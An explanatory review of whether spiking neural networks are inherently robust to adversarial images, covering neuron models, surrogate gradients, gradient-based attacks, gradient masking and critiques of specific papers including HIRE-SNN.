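# Adversarial robustness claims for spiking neural networks

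## How spiking networks work and why they are hard to attack fairly

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose units send one another all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, over a series of timesteps. Units in a conventional network pass on continuous values instead, most often through the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers borrowed the spiking design from biological neurons and value it mainly because it saves energy. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements in which a spiking network used 0.66 millijoules to classify an image of a handwritten digit and a conventional network used 111. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the figures were 102 and 1,035 millijoules.

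Both spiking and non-spiking networks misclassify adversarial inputs, such as images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Since 2019 several groups have reported that spiking networks resist such inputs better. This claim is hard to test because the strongest attacks compute how the network's error would change with each pixel. That calculation requires the derivative of each neuron's output, and because a neuron either spikes or doesn't, the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

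### One neuron, by hand

The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It keeps a running total of its input, the membrane potential V, part of which leaks away at every timestep. Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, write it as

V(t+1) = λV(t) + Σ wᵢxᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if unit i sends a spike at time t and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that connection, and λ is the fraction of the old potential left after the leak. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. In a variant called soft reset, V drops by the threshold value instead. If λ = 1, nothing leaks and the unit is an integrate-and-fire (IF) neuron. Some papers also multiply the input by 1 − λ; Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, treat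 the two versions as separate neuron models.

In one example, a single neuron with threshold 1 and λ = 0.5 starts at V = 0 and receives the same total input at each of four timesteps.

| Constant input | V at step 1 | V at step 2 | V at step 3 | V at step 4 | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05, fires | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.825 | 0.963 | 1.031, fires | 1 |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.975 | 0 |

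If the neuron has not fired before step 4, its potential at that step is 1.875 times the input, so it needs an input of at least 0.533 to fire. It fires once for inputs from 0.533 up to 0.667, twice from 0.667 up to 1, and at every step from 1 upwards. The spike count therefore rises in steps as the input increases, and no input produces exactly three spikes. If the next layer uses only the number of spikes, which is called rate coding, a drop in input from 0.60 to 0.55 makes no difference to it, but the smaller drop from 0.55 to 0.52 stops the neuron from firing. That second drop, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, is just within the change of 8/255 (about 0.031) that most of the papers in this field allow an attacker to make to a pixel.

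A neuron's spike is a step function of its membrane potential. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, a 2021 tutorial, explains that the spike's derivative is zero when the potential is off the threshold and infinite in the unlikely event that it is exactly on the threshold. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, multiplies these derivatives along each path through the network, so a single zero means that the path contributes nothing to the gradient. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) demonstrates this with a six-unit classifier. The paper plots the error as the hidden weights move in a straight line from their random starting values to their trained ones, and the curve has long plateaus where the gradient is zero.

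### Surrogate gradients

The common way out is to leave the spike alone when the network runs forwards and to pretend, in the backward pass only, that the step was a smooth curve. The slope of that curve is the surrogate gradient. If x is the membrane potential minus the threshold, and α sets how sharp the curve is, the usual shapes are these:

- arctangent: g(x) = α / (2[1 + (παx/2)²])
- triangle: g(x) = α(1 − α|x|) where |x| ≤ 1/α, and zero elsewhere
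- rectangle: g(x) = α/2 where |x| ≤ 1/α, and zero elsewhere
- sigmoid: g(x) = ασ(αx)(1 − σ(αx)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The area under each is 1, so that its running total climbs from 0 to 1 as the real step does.

The neuron in the earlier example, which received 0.52 and did not fire, was 0.025 short of the threshold at step 4. The arctangent surrogate with α = 2 gives a derivative of 0.99 there. Since V at step 4 grows by 1.875 for each unit of input, the backward pass computes a slope of about 1.86, although the true slope is zero. The magnitude is wrong, but the sign is useful because more input would bring the neuron closer to firing. With an input of 0.40, the neuron is 0.25 short, and the same arctangent still gives 0.62. A rectangle with α = 10 gives zero because it does not extend beyond a distance of 0.1 from the threshold. A wider surrogate therefore provides a gradient for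 more neurons but approximates the true step less closely.

*Spatio-Temporal Backpropagation for Training High-performance Spiking Neural Networks* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2017) turned this into the training method known as STBP. The method unrolls the network so that every timestep has its own copy of every layer, then sends the error back from each layer to the one before it and from each timestep to the one before it. The factor 1.875 above comes from the route through time, where the input at step 4 counts in full, step 3 by half, step 2 by a quarter and step 1 by an eighth. A spike resets the potential and so cuts that route at that point. In training, the calculation ends at the weights, but an attacker continues it to the pixels.

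The choice of surrogate matters more for attacks than for training. Neftci and colleagues reviewed networks that various groups had trained with different surrogate curves and concluded that success does not depend crucially on the details. Xu and colleagues attacked the same spiking networks with each of seven surrogates and found that the choice greatly changed how many inputs they could get misclassified. A likely reason is that training can adjust the weights to suit the surrogate gradient, whereas an attacker cannot change the finished network.

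According to *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024), surrogate gradients are in general not the true gradient of any smoothed error function, although Neftci and colleagues describe them that way. An attacker who follows them therefore has no guarantee that the steps all ascend the same function.

### Where the network and its spikes come from

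Surrogate gradients make it possible to train a spiking network from scratch. An older method, conversion, starts from a trained non-spiking network and keeps its weights. Conversion works because a firing rate can imitate ReLU. An IF neuron with soft reset, threshold 1 and a constant input of 0.30 fires at steps 4, 7 and 10, three times in ten steps, so its firing rate is 0.30. With a negative input it never fires, just as ReLU returns zero. To set the thresholds, Sharmin and colleagues run training images through the network, record the largest total input that any neuron in the first layer receives, and use that as the layer's threshold. They then do the same for the next layer.

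Firing rates take time to settle, and the converted networks of Sharmin and colleagues ran for 2,500 timesteps per image. When the team trained them further with surrogate gradients, 100 or 200 timesteps were enough. Networks trained directly can use far fewer, and most of those that Wang and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 used four. The number of timesteps matters to an attacker, who must backpropagate through each one. A converted network also has a non-spiking counterpart with the same weights and ordinary gradients.

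An image has to become spikes before any of this can start. Direct encoding presents the same pixel values to the first layer at every timestep and lets that layer's neurons do the firing. Poisson encoding draws a fresh random number for each pixel at each timestep and emits a spike if the pixel is brighter than the number. A pixel with brightness 0.6 then produces 2.4 spikes in four timesteps on average, in a different pattern each time. Brightening it by 8/255 would add a spike in only about 12% of runs. The gradient that an attacker computes also changes from run to run, which may look like protection until the attacker averages over many runs. (Event cameras, which report brightness changes at single pixels as timed events, need neither encoding.)

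### The attacks and their scores

A white-box attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker works without that access, usually by making adversarial inputs on another network and hoping they transfer to the target. Both work within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they may make to any input value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step:

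x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

J is the network's error on the image x with the correct label y, and the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase that error. The formula keeps only the gradient's sign, so a surrogate that gets the size of a slope wrong does no harm. But a wrong sign moves the pixel the wrong way, and a zero leaves it unchanged.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size η and recomputes the gradient after each:

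x(k+1) = Π[x(k) + η · sign(∇ₓJ(x(k), y))]

The operation Π clips each value to within ε of its value in the original image. Sharmin and colleagues, for example, took seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255.

The result of PGD depends heavily on η, and a badly chosen step size makes a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore devised Auto-PGD, which sets the step size itself. It first computes an ordinary PGD step, z, and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

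x(k+1) = Π[x(k) + 0.75(z − x(k)) + 0.25(x(k) − x(k−1))]

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and considers halving it at fixed checkpoints, which get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations, the first three fall at 22, 41 and 57. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Croce and Hein compared it with six hand-tuned versions of PGD on 43 models and, using the standard loss function, it beat the best of the six on 32 of them. The exceptions were mainly models whose defences make the gradient unreliable, where a fixed step of 2ε worked better. Auto-PGD is therefore a better default than PGD, but it still needs a useful gradient.

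Papers score attacks in two ways that are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the network misclassifies, and it depends on which inputs the attacker counts. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 400 of those. Robust accuracy is 40%. The success rate is 50% if only the 800 count, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, who attacked only correctly classified images. It is 60% if all 1,000 count and the 200 that the network already got wrong are treated as successes.

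Either score applies only to the attack used. Robust accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, which is usually impossible to compute.

### Gradient masking

Sometimes the upper limit that an attack places on robustness is far too high. If a defence gives an attacker wrong, random or zero gradients, gradient attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and whose inventors claimed robustness against white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

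The paper traces gradient masking to operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so long that gradients vanish or explode. A spiking network can have all three problems at once, because its neurons are step functions, Poisson encoding makes its input random, and unrolling it over many timesteps makes the computation long.

For operations without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues proposed computing the forward pass exactly and substituting a similar, smooth function in the backward pass. Surrogate gradients work the same way, so attacks on spiking networks through STBP already use this remedy. How well it works depends on how closely the smooth function approximates the original operation. Athalye and colleagues also warn that it often takes more iterations than usual, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

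Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses Athalye and colleagues tested, comes close to a spiking network. It replaces each pixel with a row of binary digits, so a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported that a CIFAR-10 network using it kept 50% accuracy under their own attack with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's step function with a ramp in the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 1% with half that budget and 0% with all of it. The inventors had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial inputs generated as it learns. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training reached alone. The encoding added no robustness, and it made adversarial training less effective because the attacks used in training were weak.

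A clue had been there in the original numbers. Adversarial inputs from a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. Anomalies of this kind are the main warning signs of a faulty evaluation:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks. PGD can do whatever FGSM does and then continue, so if it comes out behind, its later steps are leading it astray or it has become stuck.
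- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. Someone who has the weights can also do everything that someone without them can. If borrowed inputs fool the network more often, then adversarial inputs exist that its own gradients failed to reveal.
- Success is still rising as the attacker adds iterations. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate does not move. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they report, white-box attacks generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps. A rising curve does not prove masking, but it does mean that the published accuracy is too high.

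Athalye and colleagues list further signs: random guessing finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks missed, a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate, or an unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to zero.

The absence of these signs does not prove that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested a defence that adds learned random noise to a network's weights and that had passed the checklist of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and one version with the noise kept 60.6%. When they repeated the attack with expectation over transformation (EOT), which here averaged the gradient over 25 random runs,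 accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without it. The papers they criticise for relying on the checklist include HIRE-SNN (2021), which is about spiking networks.

### Rarer, or only harder to find

A spiking network can have high robust accuracy for two different reasons. Adversarial inputs, meaning misclassified inputs within ε of an image, may exist for fewer images than in a comparable non-spiking network. Or they may exist for just as many images, but the usual attacks have trouble finding them.

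The example worked by hand partly supports both. The neuron's drop from 0.60 to 0.55 left the spike count unchanged, and if thousands of neurons absorb small changes like that, a perturbation could die out before it reaches the output. But the drop from 0.55 to 0.52 removed the only spike, and no derivative indicated that it would. We can't tell from the equations which of these effects prevails in a deep network.

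A claim of greater robustness has to mean that adversarial inputs are rarer, not just harder to find. Athalye and colleagues argue that if finding an adversarial input takes one second for one defence and ten seconds for another, the second defence is no more robust. Carlini and colleagues likewise point out that masking can make an attack fail without reducing the space of adversarial perturbations. Needing ten seconds or ten thousand iterations does slow an attacker, but the delay tends to disappear once somebody publishes a better surrogate, and an attacker who transfers inputs from another network may avoid it entirely.

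A single better attack can show that a network has adversarial inputs that earlier attacks missed, but no number of failed attacks can show that it has none. Without a mathematical proof, the case that such inputs are rare rests on the failure of good attacks, meaning ones with surrogates that suit the network, enough iterations, averaging wherever there is randomness, and some inputs from other networks. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high white-box accuracy with low black-box accuracy as a strong indication of masking, and high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy as masking combined with a genuine gain. The size of any gain also depends on the comparison. Suppose a spiking network keeps 60% accuracy under a weak attack and 40% under a strong one, while a matching non-spiking network keeps 30% under both. Masking accounted for 20 points of the original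 30-point lead. The other 10 may be real, though a stronger attack could still reduce them.

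## The first claim of inherent robustness, 2019 to 2021

The idea that spiking networks resist attack without any added defence spread mainly through two papers from Purdue University. Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, reported the effect for black-box attacks only. A 2020 paper by several of the same people had "inherent adversarial robustness" in its title. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which proposes a training method to make spiking networks more robust, still starts from the premise that they are inherently more robust than non-spiking ones, and attributes this to the noise filtering of spiking neurons and the randomness of their input coding.

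### The 2019 comparison

In 2019 Sharmin and colleagues built three versions of an image classifier for CIFAR-10. All three used VGG-9, a plain stack of convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The first version was non-spiking. The second was a spiking network of integrate-and-fire neurons, converted from a non-spiking network. The third was a spiking network of leaky neurons, trained directly with approximate gradients. Both spiking versions took Poisson-encoded images.

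To attack the spiking versions, the team avoided the spike's derivative altogether. They copied the spiking network's weights into a ReLU network of the same shape, fed this copy the average of the Poisson spikes, and ran FGSM on it. With a budget of 8/255, the white-box results were these:

| Version | Timesteps | Clean accuracy | Points lost to FGSM | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-spiking | none | 89.5% | 27.8 | 61.7% |
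| Converted spiking | 2,000 | 85.6% | 43.5 | 42.1% |
| Trained spiking | 70 | 87.1% | 35.5 | 51.6% |

The non-spiking network lost the least accuracy, even though the attack on it was better because it used exact gradients. The attacks on the spiking networks used gradients from copies that only resembled them, so better gradients could have lowered their scores further. The spiking networks lost less accuracy than the non-spiking one only under a targeted attack, which steers each image towards one chosen wrong class.

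The claim of resistance therefore rested on the black-box tests. The team made adversarial inputs on a separately trained network and gave the same inputs to all three targets, repeating this with each kind of network as the source. The spiking targets generally lost less accuracy than the non-spiking one. The team conjectured that the randomness of spiking was responsible.

Poor transfer would also explain this. The team copied even the spiking sources into ReLU form before computing a gradient, so every adversarial input in the study came from a network that worked like the non-spiking target and unlike the spiking ones. Xu and colleagues later found that adversarial inputs made on non-spiking networks seldom fool spiking ones, so a spiking network can do well in such a test without having fewer adversarial inputs of its own.

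The attacks were also weak by later standards. Increasing the number of attack steps from two to seven made little difference on the trained spiking network. A targeted black-box attack from a non-spiking source lowered its accuracy by 6 points at a budget of 8/255 and by only 22 points at 64/255. Inputs from a spiking source lowered it by 50 points at the larger budget. The team concluded that spiking networks produce stronger attacks, but reported the reverse in 2020.

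### The 2020 comparison

In their second paper, Sharmin and colleagues again compared a non-spiking network, a converted network and one trained with surrogate gradients. They used VGG5 and ResNet20 (a 20-layer network with shortcut connections) on CIFAR-10, and VGG11 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The budget was 8/255 and PGD took seven steps.

This time the attack on the trained spiking network used that network's own surrogate gradients. It also needed a gradient through the Poisson encoder, whose output is random. Bu, Ding and colleagues (*Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, 2023) treat the encoder's derivative as 1, because a pixel's average spike rate equals its brightness. They note that the 2020 method is mathematically equivalent.

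Robust accuracy under PGD came out as follows:

| Network and dataset | Attack | Non-spiking | Trained spiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | White-box | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | White-box | 8.5% | 6.3% |

Under white-box attack, the spiking VGG5 classified about 380 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the non-spiking VGG5 about 180, a gain of two percentage points. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. But both networks still misclassified more than 96% of the images, and a longer attack might have fooled them on the rest. The attack used seven steps, far fewer than the 100 or more that Carlini and colleagues report for such attacks. Stopping early favours the spiking network because its attacker has only approximate gradients to follow.

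The 2020 paper also reported that spiking networks produce weaker adversarial inputs. If so, the white-box attack on the spiking network was weaker than the one on its non-spiking counterpart, and that difference alone could account for a two-point lead. On CIFAR-100, the non-spiking network was 2.2 points ahead despite this bias. Wang and colleagues have since argued that vanishing gradients make such tests of spiking networks unreliable in general.

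The black-box gain of 6.7 points is larger, and white-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, so the results don't show the reversal that is often a sign of masking. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. The converted network scores 9.6% under black-box PGD in the results above, but a second table lists 4.7%, 11.6% and 9.7% for the three networks under black-box PGD. If the networks are in the same order, the second table ranks the converted network first and the trained one second. Because the gain changes this much between the two tables, it is weak evidence for a theory.

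If the first set of figures is right, sending spikes did almost nothing for robustness by itself. The converted network sends spikes, yet it scored 9.6%, against 9.3% for the non-spiking network whose weights it shares. The trained spiking network's advantage must therefore come from something the converted network lacks.

The two spiking networks differed in several ways. The converted network ran for 2,500 timesteps, and its neurons did not leak. The trained network ran for far fewer timesteps with leaky neurons, and further training had moved its weights away from those of the non-spiking network. The team's two explanations, coarse input coding and leak, correspond to the first two differences. The change in weights is a third possible explanation. Training on noisy spikes might teach any network to tolerate small disturbances, and adversarial inputs made for another network transfer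 less well when the weights differ. To separate these causes, someone would have to train a non-spiking network on equally noisy inputs and attack it in the same way.

If the second set of figures is right, the network with the finest coding and no leak did best, and neither explanation predicts that.

### Does coarse coding round an attack away?

A network that processes an image over T timesteps receives each pixel as a spike count between 0 and T. With few timesteps the count is coarse, and a small change in brightness may not alter it. In support of this argument, Sharmin and colleagues found that reducing the number of timesteps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under black-box attack by about 5 points.

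Rounding is probably not the main effect here, because a brightness change of 8/255 adds more than one spike on average. Over 50 timesteps, one spike represents 0.02 of the brightness range, so the change adds an average of 1.6 spikes. Over 150 timesteps, it adds 4.7.

A shorter window makes the spike count noisier relative to the attacker's change. For a pixel of brightness 0.5, the Poisson spike count has a standard deviation of 3.5 over 50 timesteps and 6.1 over 150. The attacker's change is 0.44 standard deviations in the short window and 0.77 in the long one. Over the converted network's 2,500 timesteps, it would be 3.1. With fewer timesteps, the change is harder to distinguish from the random variation that is present even without an attack.

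The random errors hide a change to one pixel much better than a change to a whole image. For example, a first-layer neuron might take input from a patch of three by three pixels in three colours, 27 values in all, with weights of equal size. An attacker can move every value in the direction that pushes the neuron's total the same way. The 27 changes then add up, while the random errors partly cancel. At 50 timesteps, the combined change is 2.3 standard deviations of the combined random error. Later layers combine many such neurons. An attacker who does not average gradients over several runs might still miss the best direction.

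Actual rounding happens inside the network, in the neurons' spike counts, but it doesn't shrink changes on average. If a neuron rounds its input to the nearest tenth and an attacker raises that input by 0.03, the output stays the same for 70% of starting values. It rises by 0.1 for the other 30%, so the average change is still 0.03.

An attacker also chooses changes deliberately and can target neurons whose potential is close to the firing threshold. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies these neurons as a key limit on the robustness of directly trained networks, because a small disturbance can switch them from silent to firing or back. In its experiments, an undefended spiking VGG-11 kept 5.92% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under FGSM, an attack that takes only one step.

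*Defensive Quantization* (2019) provides further evidence, from non-spiking networks. It found that networks that round their internal values to a few bits could match full-precision networks on clean images yet be much easier to fool. The proposed explanation is that a perturbation grows relative to the signal as it passes from layer to layer. Rounding tends to remove a small perturbation, but it further enlarges one that is big enough to cross into the next interval. The effect was worse with fewer bits, and even five-bit rounding reduced robustness. A spiking neuron's firing rate over 50 timesteps has 51 possible values, a little under six bits.

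So the 5-point gain may be real in that experiment without being evidence for rounding. The gain was also measured only under a black-box attack. Changing the number of timesteps changes how closely the target resembles the network the attacker used to make the inputs, and the gain could reflect that difference. A white-box attack with averaged gradients at both window lengths would have tested the argument more directly.

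### Does leak shrink a perturbation?

The second explanation starts from the firing rate of a leaky neuron. Suppose the neuron has threshold θ, begins at V = 0 and receives the same input I at every timestep. After n timesteps without a spike, the inputs have added up to

V(n) = I(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = I(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

The neuron fires when V(n) reaches θ. Setting the two equal gives λⁿ = 1 − θ(1 − λ)/I, and taking logarithms gives the time to the first spike:

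n = ln[1 − θ(1 − λ)/I] / ln λ

A spike resets the potential to zero and the cycle repeats, so the firing rate is one spike per n timesteps:

r = ln λ / ln[1 − θ(1 − λ)/I]

Sharmin and colleagues use this formula to link leak to spike rate. In a simulated neuron, n rounds up to a whole timestep. As λ approaches 1, the rate approaches I/θ, the rate of a neuron without leak, which is linear in I. If I is θ(1 − λ) or less, the leak removes charge as fast as it arrives and the neuron never fires.

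A smaller λ means more leak and, for the same input, a lower firing rate. The team argued that leak therefore also reduces the effect of an adversarial change. In their one-neuron demonstration, leak reduced a perturbation from 0.6 to 0.3. In their full networks, more leak raised accuracy under black-box attack by 3 to 6 points.

The formula does show that leak lowers the rate. It does not show that leak lowers the change in the rate, which is what a perturbation passes on to the next layer. Here is what happens with θ = 1 when an attacker raises the input from 0.60 to 0.63:

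| λ | Rate at 0.60 | Rate at 0.63 | Change | Change relative to the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no leak) | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.030 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.578 | 0.610 | 0.032 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.439 | 0.052 | 14% |

Increasing the leak lowers the firing rate, but the same perturbation then changes it more, because the slope of this curve is steeper than it would be without leak for any input at which a leaky neuron fires. Bu and colleagues use the same formula and note that its slope approaches infinity where firing begins. A perturbation that leaves the neuron silent has no effect on the firing rate, but neither does any signal of that size.

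Leak does make an isolated disturbance fade. An attacker who alters a still image, however, alters it for the whole presentation, and the change enters at every timestep along with the rest of the picture. In the equation for V(n), an input of I + δ gives

V(n) = (I + δ)(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

Leak multiplies the signal I and the perturbation δ by the same factor, so the ratio of δ to I does not change. With λ = 0.5 and four timesteps, that factor is 1.875, compared with 4 without leak.

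A network also has to classify images, so training will compensate for the weakened signal. For the neuron with λ = 0.5 to fire at a rate of 0.6, as it would without leak, its weights must grow by about 22%. The larger weights also amplify the perturbation. The attacker's 5% change to the input then raises the rate from 0.600 to 0.656, nearly twice its effect without leak.

Another paper from the same university shows that trained networks do compensate in this way. Chowdhury, Lee and Roy (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Leak in Spiking Neural Networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three leak settings and nearly equal clean accuracy, from 89.65% to 90.3%. Average spiking activity was 9.45% with a leak time constant of 30, meaning that a potential decays to about a third over 30 timesteps, and 4.94% with no leak. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the figures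 were 14.07% and 11.85%. Leak therefore raised spiking activity in the trained networks, although it lowers the spike rate in the single-neuron formula. Neurons in the leaky networks received larger weighted inputs in every layer, and the team explains that training has to raise these inputs or too few spikes would reach the deeper layers.

Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless found that leak helps against random noise. They added Gaussian or impulse noise at eight levels of severity, drawing it afresh at every timestep, and the leaky networks lost less accuracy than those without leak. By their analysis, a leaky neuron acts as a low-pass filter, which passes on slow changes in its input and suppresses fast ones. Noise that differs from one timestep to the next has many fast components, so the neuron filters out much of this noise.

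An adversarial change to a still image stays constant for the whole presentation, so it has almost no fast components. Chowdhury and colleagues state that slow noise components pass through leaky and non-leaky neurons similarly and harm both. The filtering by leaky neurons is therefore a good reason to expect robustness to a flickering sensor, but not to an image that an attacker has altered once and then presented normally.

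The only remaining support for the leak argument is the gain of 3 to 6 points, which was also measured only under black-box attack. The gain may arise only because a different leak makes the target network less similar to the one used to craft the attack. Bu and colleagues later ran white-box attacks on VGG-11 networks with λ from 0.5 to 1 and found no advantage over a non-spiking network at any setting.

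### Firing threshold and time window

In *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) asked whether spiking networks are robust regardless of their settings. They tested this using white-box PGD attacks on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

An initial test compared a five-layer non-spiking network with a spiking one of the same size. The non-spiking network was more accurate up to an attack budget of 0.5. Beyond that, its accuracy fell sharply, and the spiking network's lead grew to more than 50 percentage points.

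The team then trained a spiking version of LeNet-5, a small and well-known digit classifier, with many combinations of firing threshold and time window. The default was a threshold of 1 and a window of 64 timesteps. They set aside combinations that reached less than 70% clean accuracy and attacked the rest with budgets of 1 and 1.5. The results varied enormously:

| Threshold | Timesteps | Result |
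|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56 | 95% clean accuracy, 8% at a budget of 1 |
| 0.75 | 72 | 97% clean accuracy, a loss of only 6% at a budget of 1 |
| 1 | 48 | up to 85 points above the non-spiking LeNet-5 |
| 2.25 | 56 | below the non-spiking LeNet-5 |

The first two networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images, so clean accuracy does not predict accuracy under attack. El-Allami and colleagues concluded that spiking networks are inherently robust, but that their robustness depends heavily on these two settings. Robustness that appears or disappears with the threshold is not inherent in any strong sense. The best result also came from a search over many spiking networks, while the only non-spiking network was a LeNet-5.

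The budgets are a bigger problem. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same solid grey. Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can then do better than guessing, which means about 10% accuracy on ten digits. With a budget of 1, an attacker can replace any digit with any other. If a network kept about 91% accuracy at that budget, the result would show only that PGD had failed to find adversarial inputs that certainly exist.

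The paper does not state its pixel scale, so its budgets may be smaller than they appear. Programmers often rescale MNIST by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.308. If the team did so, budgets of 1 and 1.5 correspond to 0.31 and 0.46 of the brightness range. The first is sensible, since people can often still read a digit after changes of 0.3. The second nearly erases the digit, because black can rise to 0.46 and white can fall to 0.54.

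MNIST is a poor test of general robustness because most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white. After a change of 0.31, a black pixel is still darker than 0.5 and a white one is still brighter, so a threshold at 0.5 restores the original. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that a leading defence on this dataset did not do much better than this kind of thresholding. Spiking neurons apply thresholds by design, and a well-placed threshold might remove much of an attack on MNIST. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such gap between dark and light pixels, so a threshold would not clean them up in the same way.

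The threshold can also affect the attack without affecting the network's robustness. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020) describes networks whose second-to-last layer fires so often that gradient attacks get caught in a "trap" region. Raising that layer's threshold only while computing the adversarial inputs made the attack more effective against the original, unaltered network.

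That result suggests another possible explanation for the differences that El-Allami and colleagues found. Changing the threshold or time window changed both the network and the gradients that PGD followed. The network with threshold 0.75 may have had fewer adversarial inputs than the one with 0.25, or PGD may have been less effective at finding them. Testing the robust network on adversarial inputs made for the fragile one could have helped distinguish these explanations, as could attacking it with gradients computed at a different threshold.

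*Resiliency of SNN on Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Paudel, Itani and Tragoudas, 2021) found that spiking networks are not inherently robust to many attacks that change only a few pixels but may change each of them a great deal. The tests were run both in software and on SpiNNaker, a computer built for spiking networks. Coarse coding offers little protection against such attacks, because a pixel that goes from black to white gains a spike at nearly every timestep.

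## HIRE-SNN and the attacker's choice of surrogate gradient

The Purdue experiments used Poisson-encoded images and mostly long time windows. In *HIRE-SNN*, Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021) found that the reported robustness mostly disappears in networks that use direct encoding and run for only six to ten timesteps. Under white-box PGD, a spiking VGG11 on CIFAR-100 kept 2.9% accuracy, compared with 8.2% for its non-spiking counterpart. Under black-box PGD, the figures were 6.2% and 15.3%. Shortening the time window did not help, and leak reduced perturbations only at some settings. They concluded that most of what protects Poisson-encoded networks is missing in directly encoded ones or needs careful tuning, and designed the HIRE-SNN training method to supply the missing robustness.

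### Noise that changes halfway through an image

Ordinary training with direct encoding shows the network the same image at every timestep and updates the weights once, at the end. HIRE-SNN splits the timesteps into equal periods, normally two, and changes the image slightly between them. With the eight timesteps used for VGG11, one batch of images goes through these steps:

1. The network receives the images plus some noise κ for timesteps 1 to 4. This noise is left over from the previous batch.
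2. Backpropagation through those four timesteps gives the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, the firing thresholds, the leak factors and the pixels.
3. The pixel gradient changes the noise: κ ← clip(κ + εₛ · sign(∇ₓL), −εₜ, +εₜ), where L is the error, εₛ is the step size and εₜ is the largest noise allowed.
4. The other gradients update the weights, thresholds and leak factors.
5. The network receives the same images with the new noise for timesteps 5 to 8, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

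The backward pass uses a triangular surrogate. For VGG11, both εₛ and εₜ were 0.025, so the noise on any pixel can only be −0.025, 0 or 0.025. The noise comes from gradients for other images during the first period, and includes a step aimed at the current images only in the second. HIRE-SNN is therefore a mild form of adversarial training, with a single FGSM-like step per image and a budget below the 8/255 (0.031) that the team later allowed the attacker.

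The method takes no extra training time because the network has to run for eight timesteps anyway. It also needs up to about 25% less memory because each backward pass covers only half of those timesteps. Kundu and colleagues also ran a control experiment that supports the comparison with adversarial training. When they replaced the crafted noise with Gaussian noise of similar size, robustness barely improved. Crafted noise did better than Gaussian noise by up to 6.5 percentage points under white-box attack and 9.7 under black-box attack.

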